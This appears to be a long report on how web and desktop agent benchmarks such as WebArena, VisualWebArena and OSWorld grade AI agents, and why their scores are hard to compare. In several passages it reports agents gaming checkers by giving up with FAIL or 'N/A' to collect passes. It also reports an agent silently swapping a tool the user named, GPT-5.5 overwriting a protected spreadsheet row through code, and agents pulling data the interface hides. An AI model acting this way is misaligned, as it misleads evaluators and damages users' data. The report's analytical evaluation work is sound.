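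The biggest change is that the agent no longer answers in free text. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* explains that it has to fill in a short form in JSON, which includes:

- what kind of task it carried out (retrieving data, navigating or changing something)
- whether it succeeded or, if not, what went wrong
- the data it retrieved, if any.

One task asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The agent might return 12 for "Jan", 7 for "Feb", 5 for "March" and so on. The checker treats these labels as months and converts them to full names before comparing them with the reference. It also converts dates, prices, addresses and coordinates to a standard form, using separate rules for each. This method replaces both substring matching and the LLM judge, so the same answer always gets the same verdict.

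The task instructions now also specify the form of the answer. One original task asks for the "full address" of every US international airport within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls, and agents interpreted "full address" differently. The new version asks for a name, a state and a zip code. ServiceNow illustrates the old problem with a leaderboard agent's answer, which gave the address of Buffalo's airport in great detail. The answer also had a more basic fault, because it claimed there was only one such airport, while ServiceNow's sample answer lists two.

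For unachievable tasks, the agent now has to choose a specific error, such as "not found" or "permission denied", instead of answering "N/A" or leaving the reply empty.

The new version checks navigation and changes by recording the traffic between the browser and the site. For "Open my todos page", the checker looks for a successful request to GitLab's to-do page, and for a task that changes something, it looks for the request that made the change. Unlike the old JavaScript locators, the checker doesn't depend on page layout. It also doesn't need the sites to be running, so testers can regrade an old run after someone corrects a reference.

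Combining the form with the traffic record catches some false positives. For example, an agent that misunderstands a request for a piece of data might only open the page that contains it. The original checker could pass this run because the agent reached the right page. The new checker fails it because the agent reports that it was navigating.

The form can also cause a new kind of failure. If the user only wants the to-do page opened, and the agent opens it but reports that it was retrieving data, the run fails even though the right page is on the screen. ServiceNow argues, reasonably, that the label shows whether the agent understood the task, but the score then also measures how well the agent fills in the form.

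*WebArena Verified*, the 2025 workshop paper by El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues that introduced the new version, reports that the new version reduced false negatives by about 11% for one baseline agent. The effect could be larger or smaller for other agents, since an agent that already writes short, tidy answers benefits less from a better text comparison. The paper also introduces averages by template, so that templates with many variations don't count more than those with few, and adds 95% confidence intervals.

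The size of the repaired benchmark's "Hard" subset depends on the version. The workshop paper describes a subset of 137 tasks, which cuts the cost of testing by 83%, while the later release in ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* has 258. A score on "WebArena Verified Hard" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester gives the version. The software adds its version number to each result, along with checksums (short codes that change if anyone edits the tasks or the checker).

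### Surfer 2's corrections

Before testing the agent Surfer 2, Andreux and colleagues at H Company, which builds agents that operate computers, reviewed the tasks by hand and corrected 71 of them. One reference answer listed 24 orders for a customer who had 21, and one reference address sorted a list by the wrong setting. Other corrections were minor, such as changing "canlled" to "cancelled", so not all 71 tasks had wrong answers.

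Andreux and colleagues also replaced `exact_match` and `must_include` with the majority verdict of five LLM judges, all running GPT-4.1. This can raise a score, because the judges can accept a right answer in different words, or lower it, because they can reject a wrong answer that happens to contain the reference. Voting removes some random errors, but it doesn't help when all five copies of the model make the same mistake. They put the error rate of LLM-based evaluation at 5–10%.

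Surfer 2 scored 69.6% with the corrected tasks and 67.4% without them, a difference of 2.2 points, or about 18 tasks. Andreux and colleagues present the 67.4% as a more transparent comparison and say that it still beats the previous best result. But both runs used the five judges, so neither shows what Surfer 2 would have scored under WebArena's original rules. Surfer 2's developer also had an obvious conflict of interest in correcting a test of its own product, although it published examples of the changes.

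### An audit of the runs marked as failures

WebArena-Lite is a selection of 165 WebArena tasks that makes repeated testing cheaper. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on it in four settings, varying the maximum number of steps and whether the agent got a short guide to doing that kind of task. In all four, the harness kept a structured memory of the agent's progress.

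They first ran the original WebArena checker. For every run it marked as failed, reviewers then examined the state of the site, the screenshots, the actions and the final answer. They changed a verdict only if they had evidence, other than the agent's own claims, that the agent had met the requirements.

| Step limit | Guide | Original checker | After human review | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
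| 15 | No | 49 (29.70%) | 58 (35.15%) | 5.45 |
| 15 | Yes | 49 (29.70%) | 61 (36.97%) | 7.27 |
| 25 | No | 43 (26.06%) | 57 (34.55%) | 8.49 |
| 25 | Yes | 51 (30.91%) | 63 (38.18%) | 7.27 |

Between 8% and 11% of the checker's "fail" verdicts were wrong. The common causes were correct answers in an unexpected format, changes the checker missed, and runs where the agent got the right result but ended in a way the checker didn't accept.

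In one run, the agent had to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. It calculated about three hours and 24 minutes but repeatedly wrote its final action in an invalid format. In another run, it had to produce a sales report for February. It entered the dates but never ran the report, although its memory recorded substantial progress. The reviewers left this second run marked as a failure.

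The corrections also change how the settings compare. Without the guide, the original checker counts six fewer successes with 25 steps than with 15. After the review, the difference is one task. Gan and colleagues warn against comparing the two step limits directly, but most of the apparent drop came from the checker. After the review, the guide seems to help, by three tasks with 15 steps and six with 25, but neither gain is statistically significant, and each setting had only one run per task.

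The reviewers didn't look at runs that the checker had passed, so their corrections could only raise the score. If some of those passes were false positives like those Zhu and colleagues found, the true score is lower than the corrected one.

The checker was still right about most of the failures. In the best setting, it marked 114 runs as failures, and the reviewers agreed on 102. In 32 of these, the agent failed mainly because it scrolled up and down without learning anything new. In another 13, it answered before it had the necessary evidence.

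Gan and colleagues reset the sites before each evaluation, but they report that a change from the previous run may have carried over in at least one task. They also found a guide that came close to giving away the answer.

### Current scores on different versions

The latest results come from different versions of the tasks and the checker. The table combines Steel.dev's list of WebArena scores with results reported by developers and auditors.

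| Harness | Model | Tasks and checker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebTactix (February 2026) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Original WebArena, 799 tasks | 74.3% |
| OpAgent (January 2026) | Gemini 3 Pro and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Original WebArena | 71.6% |
| ColorBrowserAgent (December 2025) | GPT-5 | Original WebArena | 71.2% |
| Surfer 2 (October 2025) | o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Holo1.5 | 812 tasks, 71 of them corrected; five LLM judges replace string matching | 69.6% |
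| OpenAI's own, with page code and screenshots | GPT-5.4 | WebArena Verified | 67.3% |
| NVIDIA's own, with a limit of 100 steps (October 2026) | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | Original WebArena, 812 tasks | 50.3% |
| Structured memory and guide, 25 steps (October 2026) | GPT-5.5 | WebArena-Lite, 165 tasks, original checker | 30.9% |

The 67.3% comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. The newer GPT-5.5 has a score less than half as high in the table. Checker errors explain only a small part of this gap, because human review raised GPT-5.5's score to 38.2%. The tasks also differed, and the agent in the audit had to work from simplified page code, stop after 25 steps and write its actions in a format it sometimes got wrong. The two scores therefore can't show which model is better at using websites.

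Even scores on the original benchmark don't always cover the same tasks. WebTactix reports 594 successes and 205 failures, leaving out 13 tasks marked "N/A". Counting those as failures would lower its score from 74.3% to 73.2%. That would still be the highest on the list, but the lead over OpAgent would shrink from 2.7 points to 1.6.

The repaired version has the same problem. *Web$hell* (2026), which presents a new interface for web agents, uses only 789 of WebArena Verified's 812 tasks because the researchers couldn't download the Wikipedia data for the other 23.

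Small differences can also be due to chance. NVIDIA tested a compressed copy of Nemotron 3.5 Bolt that needs much less memory, and it scored 50.9%, compared with 50.3% for the full version. That gap is only five tasks, so compression probably didn't improve the model.

The best entries for the original WebArena date from the winter of 2025–26, so they are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. None of the single-attempt scores in the table reaches the students' 78.24%. Surfer 2 reached 84.9% when a task counted as a success if any of ten attempts passed, an advantage the students did not have. The students' score comes from 170 of the original tasks, with the original instructions. Clearer instructions and corrected references would probably have raised it too, so a fair comparison with people on WebArena Verified would need a new human test.

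## VisualWebArena: tasks and checks that depend on images

VisualWebArena extends WebArena with tasks meant to require seeing the page. For example, a user might want a green polo shirt when the shop shows the colour in a photo but doesn't mention it in the text. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) keeps WebArena's self-hosted sites and its checks on answers and final pages, and adds functions for checking images. The Carnegie Mellon University team included some of WebArena's creators.

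### The sites and the tasks

The benchmark has 910 tasks on three sites. The shop and the forum come from WebArena. The third is a new classifieds site with 65,955 listings that Koh and colleagues collected from Craigslist over three weeks. The percentages in their results imply 466 shopping tasks, 234 classifieds tasks and 210 forum tasks. Some tasks involve a second site or a copy of Wikipedia.

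Six graduate students wrote 314 templates, which produce 2.9 tasks each on average. One template is "Find me the {{attribute}} {{item}}. It should be between {{range}}." In one of its tasks, the user wants the cheapest red Toyota between $3,000 and $6,000.

In 229 tasks, about a quarter of the total, the user also supplies one or more images. In one, the user sends a photo of the Pittsburgh skyline and asks to see that city's forum, so the agent has to recognise the city to find the right page. Other tasks depend on the layout of the page, such as adding "the red one in the second row" to the shopping cart. About 17% of all tasks require the agent to read text inside a picture.

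### Numbered boxes on the screenshot

Koh and colleagues used Set-of-Marks to let an agent tell the browser where to click. A script draws a numbered box on the screenshot around every element the agent can use, and the agent gives the number of a box instead of coordinates. The agent also gets a text list of the numbers, with entries such as `[33] [BUTTON] [Add to Cart]`.

Few models could estimate coordinates well at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4V passed 15.05% of tasks with a plain screenshot and an accessibility tree, and 16.37% with Set-of-Marks, a difference of 12 tasks. The gain came from the forum and the classifieds site, where many small pictures are close together, while the shopping score fell slightly. Google's Gemini-Pro did a little worse with Set-of-Marks, so the method seems to have helped only a model that could already read its boxes.

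In *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of showing pages to the same models. In their harness, 89% of actions that located an element by its number worked, compared with 39% of actions that used coordinates. They attributed part of this gap to their own code for handling coordinates. An agent given only a bare screenshot can therefore choose the right item but fail to click on it.

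### How the checker compares pictures

The checker uses WebArena's text-matching functions and adds `must_exclude`, which fails a text if it contains any forbidden phrase. This function can confirm that an agent removed something from a page.

The checker has two new functions for images. One, `eval_vqa`, gives an image and a question to BLIP-2, a vision model from 2023, and passes if the model's reply contains the recorded answer. Koh and colleagues intended it for open-ended requests such as "Buy me a green hoodie under $10", where listing every acceptable product would be impractical.

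The other function, `eval_fuzzy_image_match`, tests whether two images are nearly the same. It suits tasks where the agent must post the user's images in appropriate forums. It calculates the structural similarity index (SSIM), which Zhou Wang and colleagues introduced in 2004, and passes the image if the result is above a threshold between 0 and 1.

SSIM compares small windows at matching positions in the two images and averages the results. For a window x in one image and a window y in the other,

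SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness of a window and σ² is the variance of the brightness within it. The covariance σₓᵧ is high when the light and dark areas of the two windows line up. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the result stable when the other terms are close to zero. Identical images score 1.

Suppose a forum brightens a picture on upload, so that the average brightness in one window rises from 100 to 120 but the pattern stays the same. Leaving out the constants, the brightness part of the formula gives 24,000/24,400 and the pattern part gives 1, so the window scores 0.98. If the forum instead crops a thin strip from one edge, the rest of the picture shifts by a few pixels. The average brightness hardly changes, but the light and dark areas no longer line up with the original. If the covariance drops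 to a quarter of the variance, the window scores only 0.25, although a person would recognise the same picture in both cases.

The opposite error can happen with product photos. If a white background fills the same 80% of two photos, the windows in that area all score 1, and the average is about 0.8 even if the products have nothing in common. A threshold low enough to accept a cropped copy of the right picture would also accept a photo of the wrong product.

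### A green polo shirt and a red blanket

In one shopping task, the user supplies a photo of a man and writes, "Add something like what the man is wearing to my wish list." The checker opens the wish list, fetches the product pictures and puts two questions to BLIP-2:

- "Is this a polo shirt? (yes/no)"
- "Is this shirt green? (yes/no)"

Both answers must be "yes". Many different shirts could satisfy the user, and this check accepts them without a list of product codes. But it would also pass a green polo shirt for a toddler, or one with a large company logo, because neither question covers size or decoration.

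The result also depends on how the checker combines its answers when the wish list has several items. If one "yes" to each question is enough, a white polo shirt and a green jumper would pass together, though neither is a green polo shirt.

BLIP-2 can also misread a picture. It described the Pittsburgh photo as a "city skyline with many tall buildings" and missed the company logos that GPT-4V used to identify the city. Polo shirts are easier to recognize, but BLIP-2 could still misjudge a dark olive shirt or a collar half hidden by a jacket. An agent with better vision might then choose a suitable shirt and fail the task because of the checker's mistake.

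BLIP-2, the model used for these checks, also wrote the image captions that many of the original agents received. If it misidentified a turquoise shirt as green, an agent looking for a green shirt might rely on the caption and pick that one, and the checker would probably mark the choice correct. A newer vision model would make a better checker, but new scores would be harder to compare with old ones.

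In the red blanket task, by contrast, the user wants the least expensive red blanket in the "Blankets & Throws" category, so there should be only one right product. The checker opens the latest order and looks for the product code "B0983XCYK6" and the word "Red", without examining any images. No other blanket can pass, but an order would still pass if it contained three of these blankets or also included a lamp.

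This check works only if the recorded product is the cheapest. If the students who wrote the task overlooked a cheaper red blanket, an agent that found it would fail. The order page also gives the colour as text, so an agent might complete this task without looking at any pictures.

### Why giving up requires a reason

Forty-six of VisualWebArena's tasks, or 5.1%, are unachievable. The agent has to explain why the task can't be done, and GPT-4 Turbo compares this explanation with the one recorded for the task. In WebArena, the correct answer to such tasks is "N/A", and the LLM judge has accepted an empty reply.

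The stricter rule is useful because agents often gave up too early. In one achievable task, the user wanted a six-pack of green chocolate bars, and GPT-4V found the right product but stopped because the "Add to Cart" button was further down the page. If the order had been impossible for some other reason, "N/A" would have passed under WebArena's rule, but "There is no button" should fail under VisualWebArena's. An agent can still pass by guessing, since a vague explanation such as "the shop doesn't sell this" will sometimes be right.

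### The first results

Koh and colleagues gave agents different amounts of visual information. The text-only agents read an accessibility tree. The captioned agents also received a short description of each image, written by BLIP-2, including any images the user supplied. The vision agents received either all of this plus a screenshot, or the numbered screenshot with its text list.

| What the agent received | Model | Success rate |
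|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | GPT-4 | 7.25% |
| Accessibility tree and captions | GPT-4 | 12.75% |
| Accessibility tree, captions and screenshot | GPT-4V | 15.05% |
| Set-of-Marks screenshot, text list and captions | GPT-4V | 16.37% |
| The web page, as a person sees it | Seven college students | 88.70% |

Captions account for more than half of the improvement from 7.25% to 16.37%, but they leave out details. In one task, the user wanted a poster with waves added to the wish list. A GPT-4 agent given image captions added a poster whose caption mentioned a lighthouse, then removed it because nothing on the wish list page mentioned waves.

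The students attempted 230 tasks. Some of their mistakes were careless, such as putting an item in the shopping cart instead of the wish list. In other cases, they searched for a particular image for five or ten minutes, then gave up and assumed the task was impossible. A more patient agent could avoid both kinds of error. Several of the students had helped write the benchmark. They didn't attempt their own tasks, but they probably knew the sites better than an ordinary visitor.

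By December 2024, Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues had run newer models on VisualWebArena in a single harness. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 26.7% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%. On WebArena, where the agents worked without screenshots, Claude led with 36.2% to GPT-4o's 31.4%. This reversal suggests that VisualWebArena measures something WebArena does not.

### Scores in 2026

The highest score among the 2026 results below is 58.3%, from *PANDO* (2026), whose agent saves skills from earlier tasks and reuses them. The paper compares it with two other agents, SGV and WALT. *WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) uses much smaller models that anyone can download. Its agent explores and maps each site in advance. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports scores for Google's Gemini models and for a small model fine-tuned for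 web tasks.

| Agent | Models | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANDO | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 | 910 | 58.3% |
| SGV, as run for the PANDO comparison | Not listed | 910 | 54.0% |
| Gemini agent | Gemini 3 Pro | 449 | 49.0% |
| WebChallenger | GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 910 | 48.7% |
| Gemini agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 449 | 47.9% |
| WALT, as run for the PANDO comparison | Not listed | 910 | 45.2% |
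| Fine-tuned small model | A3-Qwen3.5-9B | 910 | 33.7% |

Scores from different teams are only roughly comparable. Hwang and colleagues list WALT at 52.9% with GPT-5, nearly eight points above its score in the table. That gap is larger than PANDO's lead over SGV.

PANDO's score also depends partly on skills it saved from earlier tasks. Its success rate on the last 310 tasks was 61.0%, above its overall average. Those tasks may have been easier, but most templates produce several similar tasks, so a skill saved from one could apply almost unchanged to the next. The original agents started every task from scratch.

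The best score is still about 30 points below the students' 88.7%. All of these agents use models from early 2026 or earlier, so newer models may well have narrowed the gap.

### How many tasks need pictures

Koh and colleagues intended every task to require visual understanding, yet text-only GPT-4 passed about 66 of them. It may have passed some by guessing. In one task, the user wanted a post with a picture of a keyboard, and the agent opened the most popular post in the mechanical keyboards forum. That post had no such picture, so the agent failed, but a similar guess could succeed on another task.

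The model that makes WebChallenger's decisions reads only text, but a separate vision model describes the pictures for it. The agent as a whole therefore uses the pictures, so its 48.7% is not evidence that text alone is enough.

Wei and colleagues tested this more directly by changing only how the agent saw the page. The agent received the user's own images in every case. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest of their three models:

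| How the agent saw the page | Classifieds (224 tasks) | Forum (203 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree only | 17.4% | 14.3% |
| Screenshot only | 25.0% | 7.4% |
| Set-of-Marks screenshot and text list | 27.2% | 14.8% |

The agent with the numbered screenshot passed one more task on the forum and 22 more on the classifieds site than the agent with no screenshot.

Even there, the benefit came mostly from a minority of tasks. Wei and colleagues used a simple word pattern to pick out 71 instructions that seemed to call for a screenshot. The screenshot-only agent beat the text-only agent by 16 tasks (22.5 points) on those 71, and by one task on the other 153.

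This doesn't prove that the other 153 tasks can be done from text. The screenshot-only agent often misclicked, which would hide some of the benefit of seeing the page. Both agents also failed most tasks, and the ones neither solved may depend more on pictures. Still, a higher VisualWebArena score could come from better navigation, better vision or both, and the total alone doesn't show which.

### Faults found in a later audit

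WebArena has a repaired version whose developers reviewed every task. Wei and colleagues had to audit VisualWebArena tasks themselves, which led them to exclude two of the 205 forum tasks they had collected.

One of the two tasks involves a user's forum subscriptions. The checker confirms that three forums are absent from the user's sidebar but doesn't check for the subscription the user requested, so an agent that does nothing passes. In the other task, the agent is supposed to consult the Wikipedia copy, but a model can answer from memory. This task accounted for 9 of the 11 passes on forum tasks that involve a second site, and the agent did not open Wikipedia in any of those nine runs.

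Changes left over from earlier tasks caused further false positives. The setting that should reset the forum between tasks has no effect, so subscriptions accumulate during a run. Nine tasks check the sidebar where these subscriptions appear. Six of the 37 passes on those tasks went to agents that had never visited the required forum. Correcting these passes changed the conclusion of one comparison, involving a model with very few successes.

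These faults affect few tasks, but Wei and colleagues didn't run the shopping tasks, which make up half of the benchmark and include the polo shirt task. The checker also produces false negatives, which Dong and colleagues found in three of 23 runs it had failed.

Chance affects small comparisons more. When Wei and colleagues repeated runs on the classifieds site with the same model and settings, 12–14% of tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the overall success rate moved by about one or two percentage points. The researchers estimate that two single runs on these 224 tasks must differ by roughly four points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

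## OSWorld: inspecting the files and settings of a desktop computer

OSWorld gives an agent a whole computer instead of a few websites. The agent might have to add page numbers to a document, change a setting in a media player or copy data from several files into a spreadsheet. The checker then inspects the resulting files, settings and open windows.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks, many of them from forums, tutorials and how-to sites. The set includes 268 tasks that use a single application and 101 that need several. The main applications are the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird email client, the VLC media player, the VS Code editor, the GIMP image editor, and LibreOffice's programs for documents, spreadsheets and presentations.

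The computer is a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that runs Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Testers can restore it to a saved snapshot before each task, so one task's changes don't carry over to the next, as they can in WebArena. The agent controls the mouse and keyboard through short commands such as `click(300, 540)`. It ends a run with DONE, or with FAIL if it believes the task is impossible.

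### A spreadsheet task from set-up to verdict

Each task file specifies a set-up script, a "getter" that retrieves data from the machine when the task ends, and an evaluator that compares that data with the expected result. Desktop programs store their results in so many ways that Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different evaluation functions, compared with the five they count for WebArena.

In one task, the user has a spreadsheet of people's details and wants a new sheet called "Sheet2". It should have the title "Demographic Profile" in bold white text on blue, in a cell merged from A1 to C1. Below it, the user wants three pivot tables (automatic summaries) with the percentages for sex, civil status and education. The run goes like this:

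1. The set-up script downloads the file to the virtual machine and opens it in LibreOffice Calc.
2. The agent works until it writes DONE or runs out of steps.
3. Another script brings the Calc window to the front and presses Ctrl+S, so an agent that forgot to save doesn't fail for that reason.
4. The getter copies the agent's file out of the virtual machine and fetches a reference version.
5. The evaluator checks that the pivot tables use the same row, column, filter and data fields as the reference. It also checks the text, fill colour, font colour and boldness of cell A1.

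If the reference lists "male" and "female" in rows and the agent puts them in columns, the run would probably fail because the fields differ, even though the user would see the same percentages. An agent could also wrongly pass after skipping the merged cells, because none of the listed checks covers them.

Settings tasks work in a similar way. In one task, the user wants GIMP to keep at least 100 undo steps. At the end, a script closes GIMP, and the getter fetches its configuration file. The evaluator then checks for the value 100 next to `undo-levels`.

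OSWorld creates some reference files only after the agent's run is over. Its documentation describes a task where the user wants a web page saved as a PDF without margins. The checker makes its own PDF from the same address and compares the two, so an edit to the page is less likely to break the task. The checker looks for the agent's PDF under one exact filename, which is fair here because the user asked for the default name. The task format also lets designers list several results and accept any one of them.

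### When the right answer is FAIL

Thirty of the 369 tasks are infeasible, usually because the user asks for a feature that the program has dropped or never had. The agent passes these tasks by ending with FAIL and, unlike in VisualWebArena, doesn't have to explain why.

An agent that wrote FAIL immediately on every task would therefore score 8.1%. In the first experiments, no model that worked from plain screenshots scored above 5.8%. In GIMP, 10 of the 26 tasks are infeasible, so the same agent would score 38%. Xie and colleagues noticed that some models, including Gemini-Pro, gained undeserved passes by giving up easily.

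The rule can also penalize an agent for finding a workaround. In one task classed as infeasible, the agent is told to convert a raw camera image, opened in GIMP, to JPEG. An agent that installed a separate converter and produced the JPEG would be marked wrong, because only the response FAIL counts as correct.

### Scores at release

Computer science students who hadn't seen the tasks or used the software before completed 72.36% of them. The median task took them just under two minutes. The best agent, which used GPT-4 with an accessibility tree, scored 12.24% with a limit of 15 steps.

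Inaccurate mouse clicks were the agents' main difficulty, occurring in more than 75% of a sample of 550 failed runs, even when the agent had described the right plan. People scored about the same on every type of task, but agents did far worse on tasks that needed several applications.

### What OSWorld-Verified repaired

Xie and colleagues spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing OSWorld, but users still reported about 300 problems over the next 15 months. A team of about ten people spent roughly two months on repairs, according to *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) by XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind the benchmark.

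Many problems came from the live web. Shopping sites detected that the agent was a bot and blocked it, and speedtest.net removed an export button that one task relied on. Other problems came from timing. One set-up script placed the cursor in a document by pressing the down arrow eight times, which worked only if LibreOffice had finished loading.

Checkers had also rejected correct work. One task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which had an empty line between them. An agent could reasonably change the spacing of that line or leave it alone, but the checker accepted only one result. Spreadsheet formulas equivalent to the expected ones failed too. The designers had marked a VS Code task infeasible because they thought it was impossible to set a background image, but an extension could do it.

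XLANG Lab mostly changed the checkers rather than the instructions, to keep scores as comparable as possible. The new checkers accept a range of shades for "green" and ignore missing dollar signs. Some document checks now give a score between 0 and 1, so an overall score isn't strictly the share of tasks passed.

Several of the reports came from companies that build agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. These companies have a strong reason to report correct runs that were scored as failures and much less reason to report undeserved passes, so the repairs may have corrected more false failures than false passes.

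### Errors that remain

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the tasks after this upgrade. One reviewer classified every task and another checked a random sample. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, a rate it considers normal for an AI benchmark.

In one task, the recorded answer to a calculation is 24.93, but the reviewers got 25.27. In another, the user asks to see cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and the checker also requires a pick-up and return time of 12 p.m. In a third, the user says the cells in a spreadsheet are too big and asks the agent to zoom out "a little bit". The sheet starts at 260%, and the checker accepts any lower zoom level, including an unreadable 10%.

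Many other instructions are merely ambiguous. "Align the first textbox" could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether that made the task unfair.

A task can also fail because of the machine. Dong and colleagues, who judged 10 of 57 OSWorld failure verdicts to be wrong, found a task about the battery percentage that no agent could complete. The virtual machine had no battery, and the system folder for power supply information was empty. A person testing the task on a laptop would not have noticed the problem. The right response would be to report that there is no battery, but an agent that answers FAIL gets credit only on tasks that the designers have marked as infeasible.

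About 10% of tasks still depend on live web data, and the maintainers changed another 10% of the instructions after the Verified release. Epoch AI therefore warns against comparing scores over time. The set of tasks also varies. *OSWorld*'s official website allows testers to skip eight tasks that need Google Drive, leaving 361. Inspect Evals' version supports only 246, according to its *OSWorld* page.

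### Scores above the human baseline

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results as of August 2026. These are its top agent and its result for Claude Fable 5, with some earlier scores:

| System | Date | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with accessibility tree | April 2024 | Original | 12.2% |
| Students | April 2024 | Original | 72.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | Verified | 43.9% |
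| CoACT-1 | July 2025 | Verified | 60.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, up to 100 steps | August 2026 | Verified | 86.0% |
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | August 2026 | Verified | 90.2% |

The best agents now score well above the students, but the comparison favours the agents because the students did the tasks before they were repaired, in programs that were new to them. Someone who uses LibreOffice every day would probably have done better.

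The best agents may also be close to the highest achievable score. If a tenth of the tasks still have serious errors, a perfectly competent agent might score only slightly above 90%. The exact limit is unclear because errors that make a checker too lenient don't lower scores.

### OSWorld 2.0 and its 27 checkpoints

XLANG Lab and its collaborators released a much harder successor in June 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that the new benchmark has 108 tasks and that the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the original tasks.

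In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must learn the rules from a PDF, fill in an old-fashioned reimbursement website, match receipts in an email account with charges on a bank website, and find an employee number that appears only in an earlier report. While it works, an email arrives that changes the claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that the agent can resolve only by asking the user, played by a language model. The bank, the email service and 29 other websites are copies that the testers control, which avoids the live-web problems of the first version.

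The checker tests the final state against an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, a task counts as complete only if every checkpoint passes. A separate partial score gives credit for the checkpoints that pass. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 27 independent checkpoints would complete only about 25% of its tasks.

Most checkpoints are programs that read files or records. For the rest, language models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email suits its context. These model-judged checkpoints account for 11.5% of the total score and never more than half of any one task's score.

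The table shows each model's best result with a limit of 500 steps:

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 |

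Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, so the longer tasks leave far more room to tell models apart. Small gaps still mean little, because a score near 20% on 108 tasks has a standard error of almost four percentage points. The two Opus models, for example, differ by less than three tasks. These results are from June 2026, and newer models have come out since.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had similar partial scores, which measure the share of checkpoints passed, but Opus 4.7 finished more tasks. Finishing matters more than being nearly right for an expense claim, since a finance department may reject a claim with one wrong field.

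Much of the difficulty came from the length of the tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but no model in that comparison completed one that takes more than 163 minutes. The agents typically lost track of a condition, missed a message that arrived partway through, or submitted their work without checking it.

### Using a script instead of the mouse

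Much of OSWorld requires little or no clicking through menus. Epoch AI estimates that an agent can complete about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal, a window for typing commands. In another 30% or so, it can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts.

For example, one user wants to fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet range with the value from the cell above. A person would do this in Calc. An agent can find the open file and change it directly with a few lines of Python. The checker examines only the resulting file, so both methods pass.

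Using a script instead of clicking seems legitimate when the user cares only about the result. Many people would write a script themselves if they knew how, and it may be less error-prone than hundreds of clicks. In some tasks, the user even asks for the terminal, for example to close a frozen program.

Using a different method is a fault when the instruction names one. Xie and colleagues describe a user who asked the agent to cut a clip from a video using GIMP. The agent instead used ffmpeg, a command-line program. GIMP is an image editor, so the request was odd, but the agent should have told the user that it was using a different program.

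Scripts can also break things that the normal interface protects. In an *OSWorld 2.0* task about purchase orders, GPT-5.5 edited the code inside a spreadsheet file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows below. Opus 4.7 relied more on the visible interface and kept the spreadsheet intact, but it missed an approval and also failed the task. Across 216 runs with these two models, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks. In about 14%, they extracted data that the application doesn't show its users.

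Even a legitimate script makes the score harder to interpret, because a model can improve on OSWorld by getting better at Python, which would help little with a program that has no scriptable files. Epoch AI observes that agents with tools for running code score considerably higher on the official leaderboard than those limited to the graphical interface.

Harnesses differ in how openly they offer this route. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent both mouse control and direct shell commands on OSWorld 2.0, while the main official baselines typically offer only mouse and keyboard actions. It also uses Qwen 3.7-Plus to judge the open-ended checkpoints and play the user, whereas the original experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6. A higher score could therefore come from the shell access, the different judge or a more helpful simulated user.

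Yutori's copy of the leaderboard has a separate category for models without a coding tool, which includes Fable 5's 86.0%. But an agent with only a mouse and keyboard can still open a terminal and type commands. In a harness with no coding tool, Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install a Python package for editing spreadsheets. In the OSWorld 2.0 experiments, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and other programmatic routes, compared with 37% for Opus 4.7. Someone has to read the trajectories to find out how much a model used the graphical interface.

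## Online-Mind2Web and WebArena-Pro: judging the whole run

WebArena's checkers can query the database of its shopping site because the testers host the site. On live sites such as Amazon or Booking.com, testers have no access to the company's records. Fixed reference answers also go out of date as prices, listings and page layouts change. Benchmarks on live websites therefore often judge a run from a record of what the agent did and what the screen showed.

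### WebVoyager and its screenshot judge

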